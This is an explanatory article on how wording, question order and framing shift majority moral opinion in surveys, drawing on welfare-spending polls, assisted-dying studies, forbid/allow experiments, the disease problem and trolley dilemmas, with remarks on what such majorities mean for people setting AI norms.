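# How question wording and framing change majority moral opinion in surveys

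## What a polled moral majority is and how a question can change it

In a survey of moral opinion, researchers ask a sample of people what they think is right, fair or permissible. The public usually hears the result as a majority for or against something. Campaigners and politicians use such majorities as arguments, and the people who set rules for AI systems can use them too. But the majority can depend on how the interviewer puts the question. In one American case, 23% of the public said the country was spending too little on "welfare", while 64% said it was spending too little on "assistance to the poor". Magelssen, Supphellen and colleagues (2016), in *Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order*, cite the pair as a classic example and credit it to Kenneth Rasinski, who worked with data from the General Social Survey.

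NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, runs that survey and has asked about spending since 1973. *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004* (Smith, 2006) gives the full question. Interviewers said that the country faces many problems, none of them easy or cheap to solve, and asked whether the country was spending too much, too little or "about the right amount" on each. From 1984 NORC split the sample at random, so that some people heard "welfare" and others heard "assistance to the poor". Each version is a frame, which is one way of presenting a question through its wording, the order of items, the numbers shown and the answers offered.

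The gap recurred from year to year. Rasinski, in *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government spending*, reports that 65.2% answered "too little" about assistance to the poor in 1985, against 19.8% about welfare. In 1986 the figures were 62.8% and 23.1%. Across 15 surveys and about 29,300 people, Smith found an average difference of 43.7 percentage points. The tables in *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-2018* (Smith and Son, 2019) cover 22 surveys with both wordings. In every one, a majority answered "too little" about assistance to the poor, and fewer than 26% did about welfare.

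### From answers to a majority

Finding a majority in a poll requires writing a question and its answer options, drawing a sample, calculating the percentage who gave each answer, and comparing that percentage with 50%. Each step involves choices, including how to calculate the percentages. For 2014, Smith and Son report that 50.6% said "too much" about welfare, a majority. AP-NORC (2020), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, reports 49% for what appears to be the same survey. AP-NORC's percentages add up to 97 and Smith and Son's to 100, so AP-NORC probably counted people with no opinion in the total and Smith and Son excluded them.

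A respondent who answers "too little" is expressing both a belief about how much the government spends and a judgement about how much it should spend, and only the judgement is a moral opinion.

A majority reversal occurs when a change of frame moves an answer from above half of responses to below half, or from below to above. It need not produce a majority for the opposite view. In 2018, 73.2% said the country spent "too little" on assistance to the poor, but only 23.6% said so about welfare. No answer about welfare had a majority, since 38.9% said "too much" and 37.6% said "about right". In 1994 the two frames did produce opposite majorities, with 62.4% saying the country spent too much on welfare and 59.3% saying it spent too little on assistance to the poor.

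Many wording changes shift the percentages without reversing the majority, and the size of the shift alone does not determine whether a reversal occurs. The same survey asks some people about "halting the rising crime rate" and others about "law enforcement". In 2014, 61.5% and 46.8% respectively said "too little", so the change of wording reversed the majority. By 2018 both shares had risen, to 69.3% and 54.0%, so both wordings produced a majority even though the gap between them was slightly larger.

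Sampling error, a separate problem, is the difference between a sample and the whole population that arises because the pollster interviewed only some people. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gave a particular answer, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 people and an even split, the margin is about 3 points either way, so a result of 51% cannot establish that a majority exists. A comparison of two frames with 500 people each has a margin of about 6 points, because each group has its own sampling error. The welfare gap is much larger than that. In very large samples, even a difference too small to affect the majority can be statistically significant. Smith found such a difference, averaging one point, between "improving and protecting the nation's health" and plain "health".

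In a newer experiment, from June 2024, the polling company YouGov asked half of 1,105 American adults about government "welfare" and the other half about government "assistance", and found no significant difference. The comparison could have missed an effect of a few points but is very unlikely to have missed one of forty. Unlike the older survey, however, YouGov named the recipients in both versions of many questions. With the two halves combined, 56% said the government provides too little to people who are poor. The words "to the poor", rather than "assistance", may raise support in the older survey. Other items on the NORC list also suggest this. "Assistance to other countries" was about as unpopular as "foreign aid", and only 21.7% in 2018 thought the country spent too little on "assistance to big cities".

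### Kinds of frame

*The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) distinguishes equivalence framing from emphasis framing, which researchers had often conflated. The table covers both, along with three related terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence framing | Describing the same facts in logically equivalent words | "5% unemployment" or "95% employment" |
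| Emphasis framing | Stressing different considerations about the same issue, so that the wordings are not logically equivalent | A Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech or of public safety |
| Order effect | A change in answers that comes from the order of questions, cases or options | 36% of Americans would admit Communist reporters; 73% would after a question about American reporters in Russia |
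| Response format | The form an answer must take: forced choice, choice with a further option, rating, slider or matching | "Too much or too little?", with or without "about right" |
| Numeracy | A person's skill in understanding and using numbers, including proportions and probabilities | Seeing that a risk of 1 in 20 is a risk of 5% |

A person using a slider marks a point on a line. A person doing a matching task supplies a number that would make two options equally good. When answers are ratings, there may be no percentages to compare, so researchers often report the effect size *d*, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. For example, Magelssen and colleagues asked Norwegians about assisted dying for people with a chronic disease and got an average of 2.84 on a five-point scale under one wording and 3.67 under another. The standard deviation was about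 1.4, so *d* was roughly 0.6.

Equivalence framing makes survey answers harder to rely on than emphasis framing does. In a famous problem about a disease, many people accept a policy when they hear how many people it saves and reject it when they hear how many die. The facts are the same in both versions, so they cannot justify the change. With emphasis framing, a person may have good reason to answer differently. The welfare case is closer to emphasis framing. Magelssen and colleagues say the two terms were meant to describe the same policy, but a person can want the government to help the poor and think the existing programmes do it badly. Smith and Son similarly explain that people like the idea of helping those on low incomes, but many regard welfare as a failed programme.

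### One group or two

In a between-subjects design, each person sees one frame, and researchers compare the groups' answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike except for chance differences, but researchers don't learn how any individual would have answered the other version.

In a within-subjects design, the same person answers under more than one frame. Researchers can then count how many people changed their answers, though people may notice that the questions are related and adjust one answer to fit the other.

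The choice of design matters for finding consistent respondents, those who would give the same answer under every frame being compared. Group percentages give only an upper limit on their share. If 64% say "too little" under one frame and 23% under another, at least 41% of the public would change their answer, so at most 59% can be consistent. The real share may be lower, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out in the group percentages.

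Morris (2026), in *How you word a poll question can have a large impact*, asked part of a sample of 1,035 American adults both versions of some questions, with unrelated items in between. On immigration, 45% favoured an "amnesty" and 76% a "path to citizenship", and Morris counted 51% of people as contradicting themselves. That count is probably too high. The "path to citizenship" covered only people who had lived in the country for at least ten years, paid taxes and passed a background check, so someone could consistently support it and oppose a general amnesty.

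### Two accounts of a survey answer

Researchers disagree about why wording matters because they disagree about what an opinion is. One view is that people hold fixed opinions, which survey questions measure badly. Zaller and Feldman (1992) reject this view in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*. People often change their answers even when the question stays the same. In 1980, interviewers asked the same Americans about relations with Russia and the level of government services twice, six months apart. Only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% could have done so by chance. Defenders of the fixed-opinion view attribute these changes to measurement error, arguing that a person's view is stable but hard to fit to the vague language of a survey question.

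Random error of that kind would not explain the welfare result, because the gap ran in the same direction in every survey. A defender can fairly reply that "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" are different things and that people hold a fixed opinion about each. That reply works less well for the Communist reporters question, where the wording stayed the same and only the preceding question changed.

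On the other account, people form an opinion when someone asks for it. Zaller and Feldman assume that most people have conflicting considerations on most issues, meaning reasons to favour one side or the other. People answer by averaging the considerations that come to mind at that moment, and those they have thought about recently are more likely to come up. The psychologists Roger Tourangeau and Kenneth Rasinski divided the process into four steps, each of which a questionnaire can affect: a person decides what the issue is, searches memory for relevant thoughts, combines them into a view, and fits the view to the answers on offer.

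To test their theory, Zaller and Feldman used a 1987 study in which interviewers asked people what the questions brought to mind. When people had to stop and think before answering, about three quarters showed some conflict on each of three issues. One teacher wanted more government spending in May because the schools were in crisis. In June the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. People's remarks also correlated with their answers, at about 0.7 when made just after answering and 0.4 when made just before. The higher figure may partly reflect people defending an answer they had already given. Zaller and Feldman concede that the correlations do not prove that the thoughts caused the answers.

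In *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (1987), Smith tested whether the word "welfare" makes people think of race or of waste. If "welfare" were a code word for race, answers about it should follow racial attitudes more closely than answers about the poor do, and they did not. Smith found more support for the idea that it suggests waste. In 1984, people who opposed more welfare spending tended to find their own taxes too high, while people who opposed more spending on the poor were slightly less likely to. The link between welfare and taxes disappeared in 1985, which Smith treats as an outlier, so the evidence for waste is suggestive at best.

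Rasinski found that the wording of a 1984 question about spending on cities changed the answers of more educated people most. Among people with some college education, the share answering "too little" rose from 17.9% for "assistance to big cities" to 51.0% for "solving the problems of big cities". Among people who had not finished high school, it rose from 30.0% to 49.3%. If a loaded phrase simply persuaded people who have no firm view, it should have mostly moved those with little education. Rasinski concluded that wording mainly changes what people think about, but acknowledged that direct proof was still missing.

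The view that people form opinions on the spot also has limits. Zaller later wrote that his model had overlooked attitudes that are harder to shape, including those of people who care strongly about a particular issue. Both accounts may be right about different people or different questions, but the practical difference between them is large. A better question would come closer to the true majority if opinions are fixed, but if people form them on the spot, there may be no majority to find until someone chooses a frame.

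### Two uses for a majority

A norm-setter is a developer, public body or other group that decides how an AI system should behave. It might want a moral majority for either of two reasons. The first is the correctness claim, that a majority's view is evidence of what is morally right. For example, a norm-setter that is unsure whether an AI system should ever deceive a patient for the patient's own good might hope that many people's judgement is more reliable than its own staff's. The jury theorem, a related mathematical result, concerns when majorities are likely to be correct. The second reason is the consent claim, that a majority's answers authorise a rule whether or not the rule is right. This claim appeals to a norm-setter that doubts its own standing to decide for everyone else.

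Smith warned in 1987 against basing policy on a single frame. A politician who saw only the welfare item might conclude that public assistance could safely be cut, while an administrator who saw only the item on the poor might believe that existing programmes had strong support. Polls with one wording remain common. AP-NORC (2025) reported that 54% of Americans think the government spends too little on "assistance for those in need", but readers cannot infer from that figure alone how people would have answered a question about "welfare".

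Even if a majority persisted under every wording, it would not support either claim without a further argument. Magelssen and colleagues point out that a survey can establish what people think about assisted dying, but not whether the law ought to allow it.

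## Experiments on wording and order in policy surveys

In 2019 one Norwegian poll put support for legal assisted dying at 51% and another at 77%. Aarseth, Horn and colleagues (2023), in *Norwegians’ attitudes towards legalising assisted dying*, report that each poll had a single question with the answers yes, no and don't know. The 26-point gap may be due to differences in the wording, in who took part or in how the pollsters weighted the answers. The two totals alone aren't enough to separate these explanations.

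In a split-ballot experiment, the pollster gives random halves of one sample different versions of a question, as NORC does with welfare. If the answers differ by more than chance would produce, the change in the question caused the difference.

Chance alone tends to produce larger gaps between small groups than between large ones. If shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of two groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people give a certain answer, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the shares is 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂). With about 1,500 people in each group and shares near 50%, the margin is roughly 3.5 points.

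### Assisted dying in Norway

Assisted dying covers euthanasia, in which a doctor injects the lethal drug, and physician-assisted suicide, in which the patient takes it. Magelssen and colleagues found three earlier studies of how wording affects opinion on assisted dying, but none had randomly assigned people to different questionnaires. They did so in June 2015, when a survey firm invited 22,660 members of its web panel and 3,050 completed the questionnaire. The researchers varied the wording and order of the questions to make four versions, one for each of four equal groups.

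The researchers modelled both wordings on earlier Norwegian surveys. The "concept-focused" version first defined euthanasia as a doctor intentionally killing a person at that person's request, and physician-assisted suicide as a doctor intentionally helping a person to commit suicide. It then presented short propositions, for example that the law should also permit active aid in dying for people whose chronic disease is incurable but not fatal in the near future.

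The "context-focused" version left out the definitions and both terms. Its introduction gave "self-determined ending of life", a phrase that a Norwegian campaign for legalisation often uses, as another name for active aid in dying. The questions then described a patient. The one on chronic illness described someone who was incurably ill but not dying, and whose great suffering doctors could not sufficiently relieve. People said how far they agreed that a doctor should be allowed, after careful consideration and at the patient's request, to provide aid in dying.

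Respondents answered eight questions on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with no "don't know" option. Only the three questions on terminal and chronic illness differed between the versions. Half the sample answered these three first, and the other half answered them last. Two of the other five questions concerned the most controversial proposals, assisted dying for mental illness and for people who are tired of life but not seriously ill. The table gives the average answers.

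| Proposal | Concept-focused | Context-focused | Less controversial first | Most controversial first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician-assisted suicide, terminal illness | 3.78 | 4.11 | 3.85 | 4.03 |
| Euthanasia, terminal illness | 3.63 | 3.77 | 3.65 | 3.75 |
| Assisted dying, chronic illness | 2.84 | 3.67 | 3.03 | 3.47 |
| Assisted dying, mental illness | 2.02 | 2.27 | 2.03 | 2.26 |
| Assisted dying, tiredness of life | 1.88 | 2.16 | 1.82 | 2.21 |

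All ten differences are statistically significant, but they vary greatly in size. In answers about euthanasia for the terminally ill, the effect of wording was only *d* = 0.1. For chronic illness, *d* was about 0.6 for wording and 0.3 for order.

Magelssen and colleagues call the order result a contrast effect, meaning that an earlier question pushes later answers away from it. Someone who has just rejected assisted dying for people who are tired of life can accept it for the chronically ill and still feel moderate. People who first answered about dying patients were stricter about mental illness and tiredness of life. The researchers did not ask people why they answered as they did, so this explanation is a conjecture. They add that campaigners could exploit the effect by loudly rejecting a more extreme proposal than their own.

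Changing the order of questions adds no fact about the patient, so a shift in answers caused by order is harder to justify than one caused by a fuller description. But respondents may still infer from the order what a question covers. Someone who has already seen a separate item on mental illness may agree more readily with an item on "incurable chronic disease" because they take it to exclude mental illness.

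### How far the Norwegian result can be trusted

The introductions varied together with the questions, so the researchers could not say how much of the wording effect came from each. Some evidence comes from the question about assisted dying for mental illness, which was worded the same in each version but got more favourable answers in the context-focused one. Half of the respondents answered it before the three reworded questions, when they had presumably read only the introduction. Comparing the versions within that half would isolate the introduction's effect, but the paper does not report this comparison.

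The response rate was 13.5%, which casts more doubt on the overall level of support than on the gap between versions, because the random assignment took place among respondents. Nonresponse could still distort the gap. Magelssen and colleagues concede that people with little interest in bioethics may not have responded, and such people might be the easiest to sway.

A more serious objection is that only the context-focused questions mention pain and suffering, so the two halves may have been judging different policies. Magelssen and colleagues reply that a dying patient in great pain is the standard example in this debate, and that many people who read the bare proposition will picture such a patient anyway.

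Their own results support this reply for terminal illness but count against it for chronic illness. If people already assume the suffering, mentioning it should change their answers little. That was true for terminal illness, but for chronic illness the average rose by 0.83. Many incurable chronic diseases do not involve great suffering that doctors cannot relieve, so the context-focused question described a much narrower group of patients. A person could consistently reject assisted dying for chronic disease in general and accept it for this group.

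### From an average to a majority

The average for chronic illness moved from below the midpoint of the scale to above it, but this does not prove that the majority reversed. If 49% strongly agreed, 30% were neutral, 11% somewhat disagreed and 10% strongly disagreed, the average would be 3.67, the same as in the context-focused half, even though fewer than half agreed. Only percentages for each version can show whether the majority changed. Magelssen and colleagues give percentages for the four versions combined, and their supplement contains the questionnaires.

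A later paper offers indirect evidence. Aarseth and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2015 experiment, compare its results with their own 2021 survey. For chronic illness, they report that 15% strongly agreed in 2015 and 23% agreed to some extent, a total of 38%. The pooled figure in the original paper is 51.4%, so the 38% cannot describe the whole sample. They do not say which respondents it describes, but the concept-focused half is by far the most likely. Their 2021 questions closely follow that half's wording, and in 2021 a similar level of agreement, 39%, went with an average of about 2.9. If the 38% belongs to the concept-focused half, support in the context-focused half must have been about 65%, which would mean that the wording reversed the majority.

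Order may also have changed the majority opinion. If a gap of 0.83 between averages corresponds to 27 percentage points, a gap of 0.44 corresponds to about 14, which would put the two orders near 44% and 58%. This conversion is rough, and the real percentages could differ by several points.

Magelssen and colleagues warn against simply pooling the versions, but they defend careful pooling, arguing that several ways of asking give a more detailed picture than one. This is reasonable for terminal illness, where the majorities were large; 75.8% of the pooled sample supported physician-assisted suicide. But the 51.4% majority for chronic illness depends on each wording having gone to half of the sample. Based on the inferred percentages, the pooled figure would have been about 45% if three quarters of the sample had received the concept-focused version.

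Researchers also choose which answers to count as support. In the 2021 survey of 1,167 people, 34% strongly agreed with physician-assisted suicide for the terminally ill and another 34% agreed to some extent, making a combined majority of 68%. Magelssen told the University of Oslo that it is imprecise to count people who only "somewhat agree" as in favour, because good arguments from either side could still influence them. If only firm views are counted, a third of the public is in favour, a tenth is against and most people are in between.

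### Other descriptions of assisted dying

In an earlier Australian study that Magelssen and colleagues discuss, interviewers described assisted dying in several ways to the same cancer patients. 79% supported "the idea of euthanasia" and 70% said a doctor should be able to "assist a patient to die", but only 34% thought a doctor should be able to "deliberately bring about a patient's death".

Every patient heard every question, so this was not a split ballot, and earlier questions may have influenced later answers. Still, at least 36% of the patients accepted the second description but not the third. They did not necessarily contradict themselves, because "assist a patient to die" could include stopping treatment or relieving pain, while the last description does not mention that the patient wants to die.

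In a Canadian study of 991 people, 20% could not match a description of euthanasia to the correct term, and acceptance of euthanasia was higher among people who could not tell it apart from withholding or withdrawing treatment. Support was 80.8% for "mercy killing" of a patient with great suffering and a short time to live, and 69.6% for "an injection which causes death" in a less sympathetic description. But the answer options also changed, and everyone heard the questions in the same order, so the difference may not be due to wording alone. Hagelin (2004), in *Surveys on attitudes towards legalisation of euthanasia*, compared two Swedish questionnaires with different phrasings and answers, but they came from separate surveys.

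A long American series by the polling company Gallup (2024) comes closer to the Norwegian design. In 24 surveys since 1996, Gallup has put each of two questions to a random half of the sample. Both ask what the law should allow when a patient has an incurable disease. In one, doctors would "end the patient's life by some painless means" if the patient and the family request it. In the other, the patient is living in severe pain and doctors would "assist the patient to commit suicide" if the patient requests it.

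Support was higher for "painless means" in 23 of the 24 surveys, and the gap averaged 9 points across all 24. It was widest in 2013, at 70% against 51%. The exception was 2001, when support for "painless means" was lower, at 65% against 68%. The 5-point gap in May 2024 (71% against 66%) could easily be due to chance, because each half of the sample had only 512 people and the margin of error on the gap is about 8 points after weighting. Support never fell below 50% on either question, but the 51% in 2013 came from half a sample and cannot establish that a majority existed that year.

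*Most Americans Favor Legal Euthanasia* (Yi) suggests that the "suicide" wording draws less support because the word carries social and religious stigma. Only 22% of Americans consider suicide morally acceptable. Gallup (2005) found the largest difference between the two wordings among evangelical Christians, which fits this explanation. But the questions differ in other ways. Only the "suicide" question mentions severe pain, which probably raises support, so the word itself may lower support by more than 9 points. Gallup noted in 2013 that only the "painless means" question requires the family's request.

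The two questions also describe different acts, since the doctor ends the patient's life in one and helps the patient do so in the other. Norwegians preferred physician-assisted suicide to euthanasia even in the version that used the word "suicide". The alternative in that version was a doctor "intentionally killing" someone, whereas Americans were asked about painless means. Whether "suicide" raises or lowers support may therefore depend on the phrase it is compared with.

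Both American questions are about the law. Gallup also asks whether doctor-assisted suicide is morally acceptable, regardless of whether it should be legal, and fewer people say yes. In 2013, 45% called it acceptable and 49% called it wrong, although the same survey found majorities for legalisation under both wordings. In 2024, 53% called it acceptable. In 2026, 49% did and 45% called it wrong, according to Catholic World Report's *Gallup poll* (2026). Majority support for legalisation is therefore poor evidence that a majority morally approves, because some people who disapprove of a practice do not want to ban it.

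Rasmussen Reports' *Support for Doctor-Assisted Suicide Declines* gives a lower figure for 2026, with 47% in favour of legalising voluntary euthanasia, 32% opposed and 21% undecided. In 2024, fewer than one in twenty people had no opinion on either of Gallup's legal questions. Because the pollster, year and wording all differ, the two results cannot show whether the majority has disappeared or Rasmussen merely recorded more people as undecided.

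### Forbidding and not allowing

In the assisted-dying surveys, almost every change of wording also changes what people learn about the patient or the act. The effect of wording is easier to isolate by comparing "forbid" with "allow". Not allowing an activity means forbidding it, so the share of people who would not allow it should equal the share who would forbid it.

In 1941, Rugg tested two wordings of a question about speeches against democracy. When asked whether the United States should allow them, 62% said no, but only 46% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. A majority favored restricting speech only when the question used "allow". At least 16% of the public must have been unwilling to allow the speeches but also unwilling to say they would forbid them.

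Holleman (1999), in *Wording Effects in Survey Research*, combined the results of the forbid/allow experiments since 1940 in a meta-analysis. Across questions and experiments, people said "no, do not forbid" more often than "yes, allow". The effect was quite large on average but varied enormously, partly with the complexity of the issue and the way the question described it. The usual explanation is that both verbs sound extreme, so people with moderate opinions avoid saying yes to either. They therefore count as permissive when asked about forbidding and restrictive when asked about allowing.

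Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated Rugg's experiment as part of a project to retest 13 psychological effects. They tested 6,344 people in 36 samples from the United States and other countries, and put the name of each country into the question. They report that the forbid/allow difference replicated, with a *d* of 1.96, about three times their figure for Rugg's original experiment.

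Wording alone is unlikely to produce an effect that large. With yes-or-no answers from two equal groups, it implies a gap of about 70 percentage points, as if 85% would not allow the speeches and only 15% would forbid them. The calculation may have compared "yes" answers to one question with "yes" answers to the other, in which case perfectly consistent answers would appear to show a huge effect. The paper's tables contain no percentages that could rule this out, so Holleman's meta-analysis is safer evidence that the difference is general.

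The same project retested the order effect on admitting foreign reporters, with North Korea replacing the Communist countries in the American version. People were again more willing to admit foreign reporters if they had first been asked whether the other country should admit reporters from their own. The effect was much smaller than the original 37 points. A *d* of about 0.3 corresponds to at most 15 points, which would reverse a majority only if opinion were already fairly evenly divided. Here the later answer shifts towards the earlier one, probably because the earlier question reminds people of fairness between countries.

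### Which majorities reversed

The table sorts the main cases by what happened to the majority. It also shows whether the frames gave people the same information.

| Case | Support under each frame | Effect on the majority | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting speeches against democracy, 1941 | 62% would not allow; 46% would forbid | Reversal | Nearly the same |
| Australian cancer patients | 70% "assist"; 34% "deliberately bring about" | Reversal | Possibly different acts |
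| Chronic illness in Norway, by wording | About 38% and 65%, inferred | Very probable reversal | One frame adds suffering |
| Chronic illness in Norway, by order | About 44% and 58%, roughly estimated | Possible reversal | The same |
| American assisted dying, 2013 | 70% "painless means"; 51% "suicide" | Large shift, both above half | Different details |
| American assisted dying, 2024 | 71% "painless means"; 66% "suicide" | Small shift, possibly chance | Different details |
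| Euthanasia for terminal illness in Norway, by wording | Averages of 3.63 and 3.77 | Small shift, majority holds | One frame adds pain |

The speeches and the Australian patients show the clearest reversals in percentage terms, but the two should be interpreted differently. A person may have a good reason to support assistance but oppose deliberate killing. It is much harder to find a reason for refusing both to allow a speech and to forbid it. However, someone might hear "allow" as official approval, or "forbid" as a call for a new law with penalties, in which case "not allowing" a speech differs slightly from "forbidding" it.

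In Norway, the majority view on terminal illness was the same under both wordings, and the majorities were clear. Opinion on chronic illness shifted the most, and because it was almost evenly divided, a moderate shift was enough to reverse the majority. The shift may have been larger partly because people already assumed that a dying patient was suffering, so the fuller description told them more about a chronically ill one.

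### What a split ballot leaves open

A split ballot measures the difference in responses between two versions of a question, but it can't show which version is right. In Norway, opponents of assisted dying can say that mentioning a suffering patient and the "self-determined ending of life" inflated support, while advocates can say that "killing" and "suicide" depressed it. The results are consistent with both claims. A third version might produce a result between the two, but its wording would also reflect someone's choices, and a middle result would not make it neutral.

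If the inferred Norwegian percentages are correct, at least 27% of respondents would have moved into or out of agreement had they received the other wording. Researchers cannot tell from the experiment who these respondents were, or whether they were responding to the patient's suffering or to the vocabulary. Those responding to the suffering were answering a narrower question, and their answers would help a parliament drafting a law only for patients whose suffering doctors cannot relieve, while answers that depended on the vocabulary would not.

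## Experiments on wording and order in moral dilemmas

Pollsters have little control over what respondents assume about assisted dying, but researchers who write moral dilemmas invent the whole case and can state every outcome. This lets them describe the same events in two ways. Their participants are mostly students, academics or paid online volunteers, so the percentages are a poor guide to national opinion, but they are better evidence of how far a change of framing alone can move an answer.

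### The disease problem

In the best-known of these experiments, reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak of an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. The students chose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read how many people would be saved, and the other read how many would die.

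| Frame | Certain programme | Risky programme | Chose the certain programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | A: 200 people will be saved | B: 1/3 probability of saving all 600, 2/3 of saving nobody | 72% |
| Deaths (155 students) | C: 400 people will die | D: 1/3 probability that nobody dies, 2/3 that all 600 die | 22% |

If programme A saves 200 of the 600 people, 400 die, which is programme C. Programme B has a 1/3 probability of saving all 600 and a 2/3 probability of saving nobody. Programme D is the same gamble stated in deaths, with a 1/3 probability that nobody dies and a 2/3 probability that 600 die. The expected number of survivors is 200 under all four programmes, because 1/3 × 600 = 200.

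A student could reasonably prefer saving 200 people for certain or gambling on saving everyone, but the preference should be the same in both frames because the choice is the same. Instead, support for the certain programme fell from a large majority in one frame to a small minority in the other. The gap was 50 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points given about 150 students in each group. This implies that at least half of such students would change their answer with the frame.

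Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people make risky choices. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, and each additional life makes less difference than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore has more than a third of the value of saving 600, so the certain programme looks better. With losses, 400 deaths seem more than two thirds as bad as 600, so the gamble looks better. People also give moderate probabilities too little weight, which makes a sure gain more attractive and a sure loss less attractive.

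Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether the answers are moral opinions, because the students said which programme they would "favor", not which was morally right. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, therefore leaves the experiment out of a review of moral judgements. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, treat the choice as a moral judgement because other people's lives depend on it. The distinction matters less for a government that wants guidance on policy, since opinion polls also often ask people what they favour.

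### Philosophers and other academics

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether the effect disappears among people with the training to notice it. They wrote to university departments in the United States and recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person answered two questions modelled on the disease problem, one about a disease and the other about a nuclear meltdown. One question gave the number of people saved, and the other gave the number who would die.

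In a between-subjects comparison of answers to the first question each person saw, 79% of philosophers chose the risky programme when they read about deaths and 32% when they read about lives saved. Among the other academics, the shares were 83% and 43%. The majority reversed in both groups, and the researchers found no sign that philosophers were less susceptible to the framing.

Of the philosophers, 62% said they already knew about framing effects and loss aversion (the tendency to give losses more weight than gains), and 13% claimed expertise, but the effects were no smaller among those who reported this familiarity or expertise. Requiring participants to pause and reflect also made no detectable difference. Because only volunteers took part, the difference between the frames is more trustworthy than the percentages within each frame.

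The first question also influenced answers to the second. People were more willing to gamble when reading about lives saved if they had read about deaths first, and less willing to gamble when reading about deaths if they had read about lives saved first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that the first frame served as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjusted too little.

### Reading "200 saved" as "at least 200"

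Treating the two frames as equivalent assumes that people take the numbers as exact. The psychologist David Mandel argued in 2014 that they may not. In ordinary speech, a number often means "at least this many". A host who says there are ten chairs has not lied if there are twelve. On that reading, programme A saves 200 people and perhaps more, which makes it better than a gamble with an expected 200 survivors. Under programme C, 400 people die and perhaps more, which makes it worse than the gamble in programme D. A person could then rationally choose A in one frame and D in the other, because the two frames would describe different facts.

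Schwitzgebel and Cushman give two reasons to doubt that this reading explains the result. First, answers to the second question moved towards those that people gave under the opposite frame. If the reading were the explanation, the frame should have had the same effect on both questions, since the wording was the same. Second, the effect was no smaller among experts, who presumably know that the numbers are exact.

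The first answer shows that Mandel's reading cannot be the whole explanation. How people read the numbers could still account for some of the gap, while the first question separately made responses to the second more like responses to the first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not check the second answer's assumption about how experts read the question, and they concede that other rational explanations are possible. A more direct test would be to write "exactly 200" and "exactly 400" and see how much of the gap remains.

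### Killing one and saving five

A second set of experiments uses the trolley cases, which the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. In Switch, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Footbridge, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the man, although each act kills one person and saves five. One justification is the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them.

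In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) gave people dilemmas in which one set of individuals or another would die. Half the participants read versions phrased in terms of killing, and half read versions with identical outcomes phrased in terms of saving. The wording strongly affected the answers. According to Demaree-Cotton, people were more likely to agree with diverting the trolley in the Switch dilemma when the question was worded in terms of saving the five than in terms of killing the one.

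These frames are less clearly equivalent than those of the disease problem, where anyone who knows that 600 lives are at risk can work out the deaths from the number saved. "Saving five" and "killing one" are different parts of what happens in Switch, and neither phrase implies the other. But participants knew both facts, so the wording gave them no new information about the outcome and could only change which part they were thinking about as they answered.

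Other experiments have changed who acts in the dilemma. In one case from Demaree-Cotton's review, a traveller can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. When the traveller was called Jim, 53% of people without philosophical training said he was morally obliged to shoot. When the question put "you" in Jim's place, only 19% said so. Philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 9% saying so for Jim and 36% for "you". Demaree-Cotton doubts that this is only a change of frame, because people know their own abilities and feelings but not Jim's. Someone who expects that they couldn't fire the gun may reasonably give a different answer.

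### Wrong, forbidden or not what one should do

A survey about a dilemma must also specify which judgement respondents should make. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, tested four words on 740 American adults recruited online. Each participant read 15 short stories about matters such as trolley cases, lying, incest and keeping a lost wallet. Each story was followed by a statement of disapproval, for example that turning the train was wrong. The statement used "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy", depending on the participant's group, and half of the participants saw "morally" before the word.

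On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree), the averages were 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy", all on the disapproving side of the midpoint. Adding "morally" lowered the average from 5.76 to 5.57, mainly because people judged disgusting ways of eating less harshly. The choice of word did not move the average across the midpoint, even for the kinds of story where it mattered most.

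This effect is much smaller than in the disease problem, but O'Hara and colleagues compared only words of condemnation. They did not ask whether an act was permitted, so they could not test for the gap between forbidding and not allowing seen in political surveys. The lower average for "forbidden" does fit the older finding that people are reluctant to forbid things. O'Hara and colleagues also acknowledge that giving everyone such varied stories in the same broad sequence may have hidden some differences.

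In *It's not right but it's permitted*, Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017) gave 660 online participants dilemmas in which a person could commit a smaller wrong to prevent a greater harm. Each participant judged whether the act was wrong, blameworthy, impermissible or unacceptable, whether the person should do it, and whether it was the best action. Participants judged the act more harshly on the "should" and "best action" questions than on the other four.

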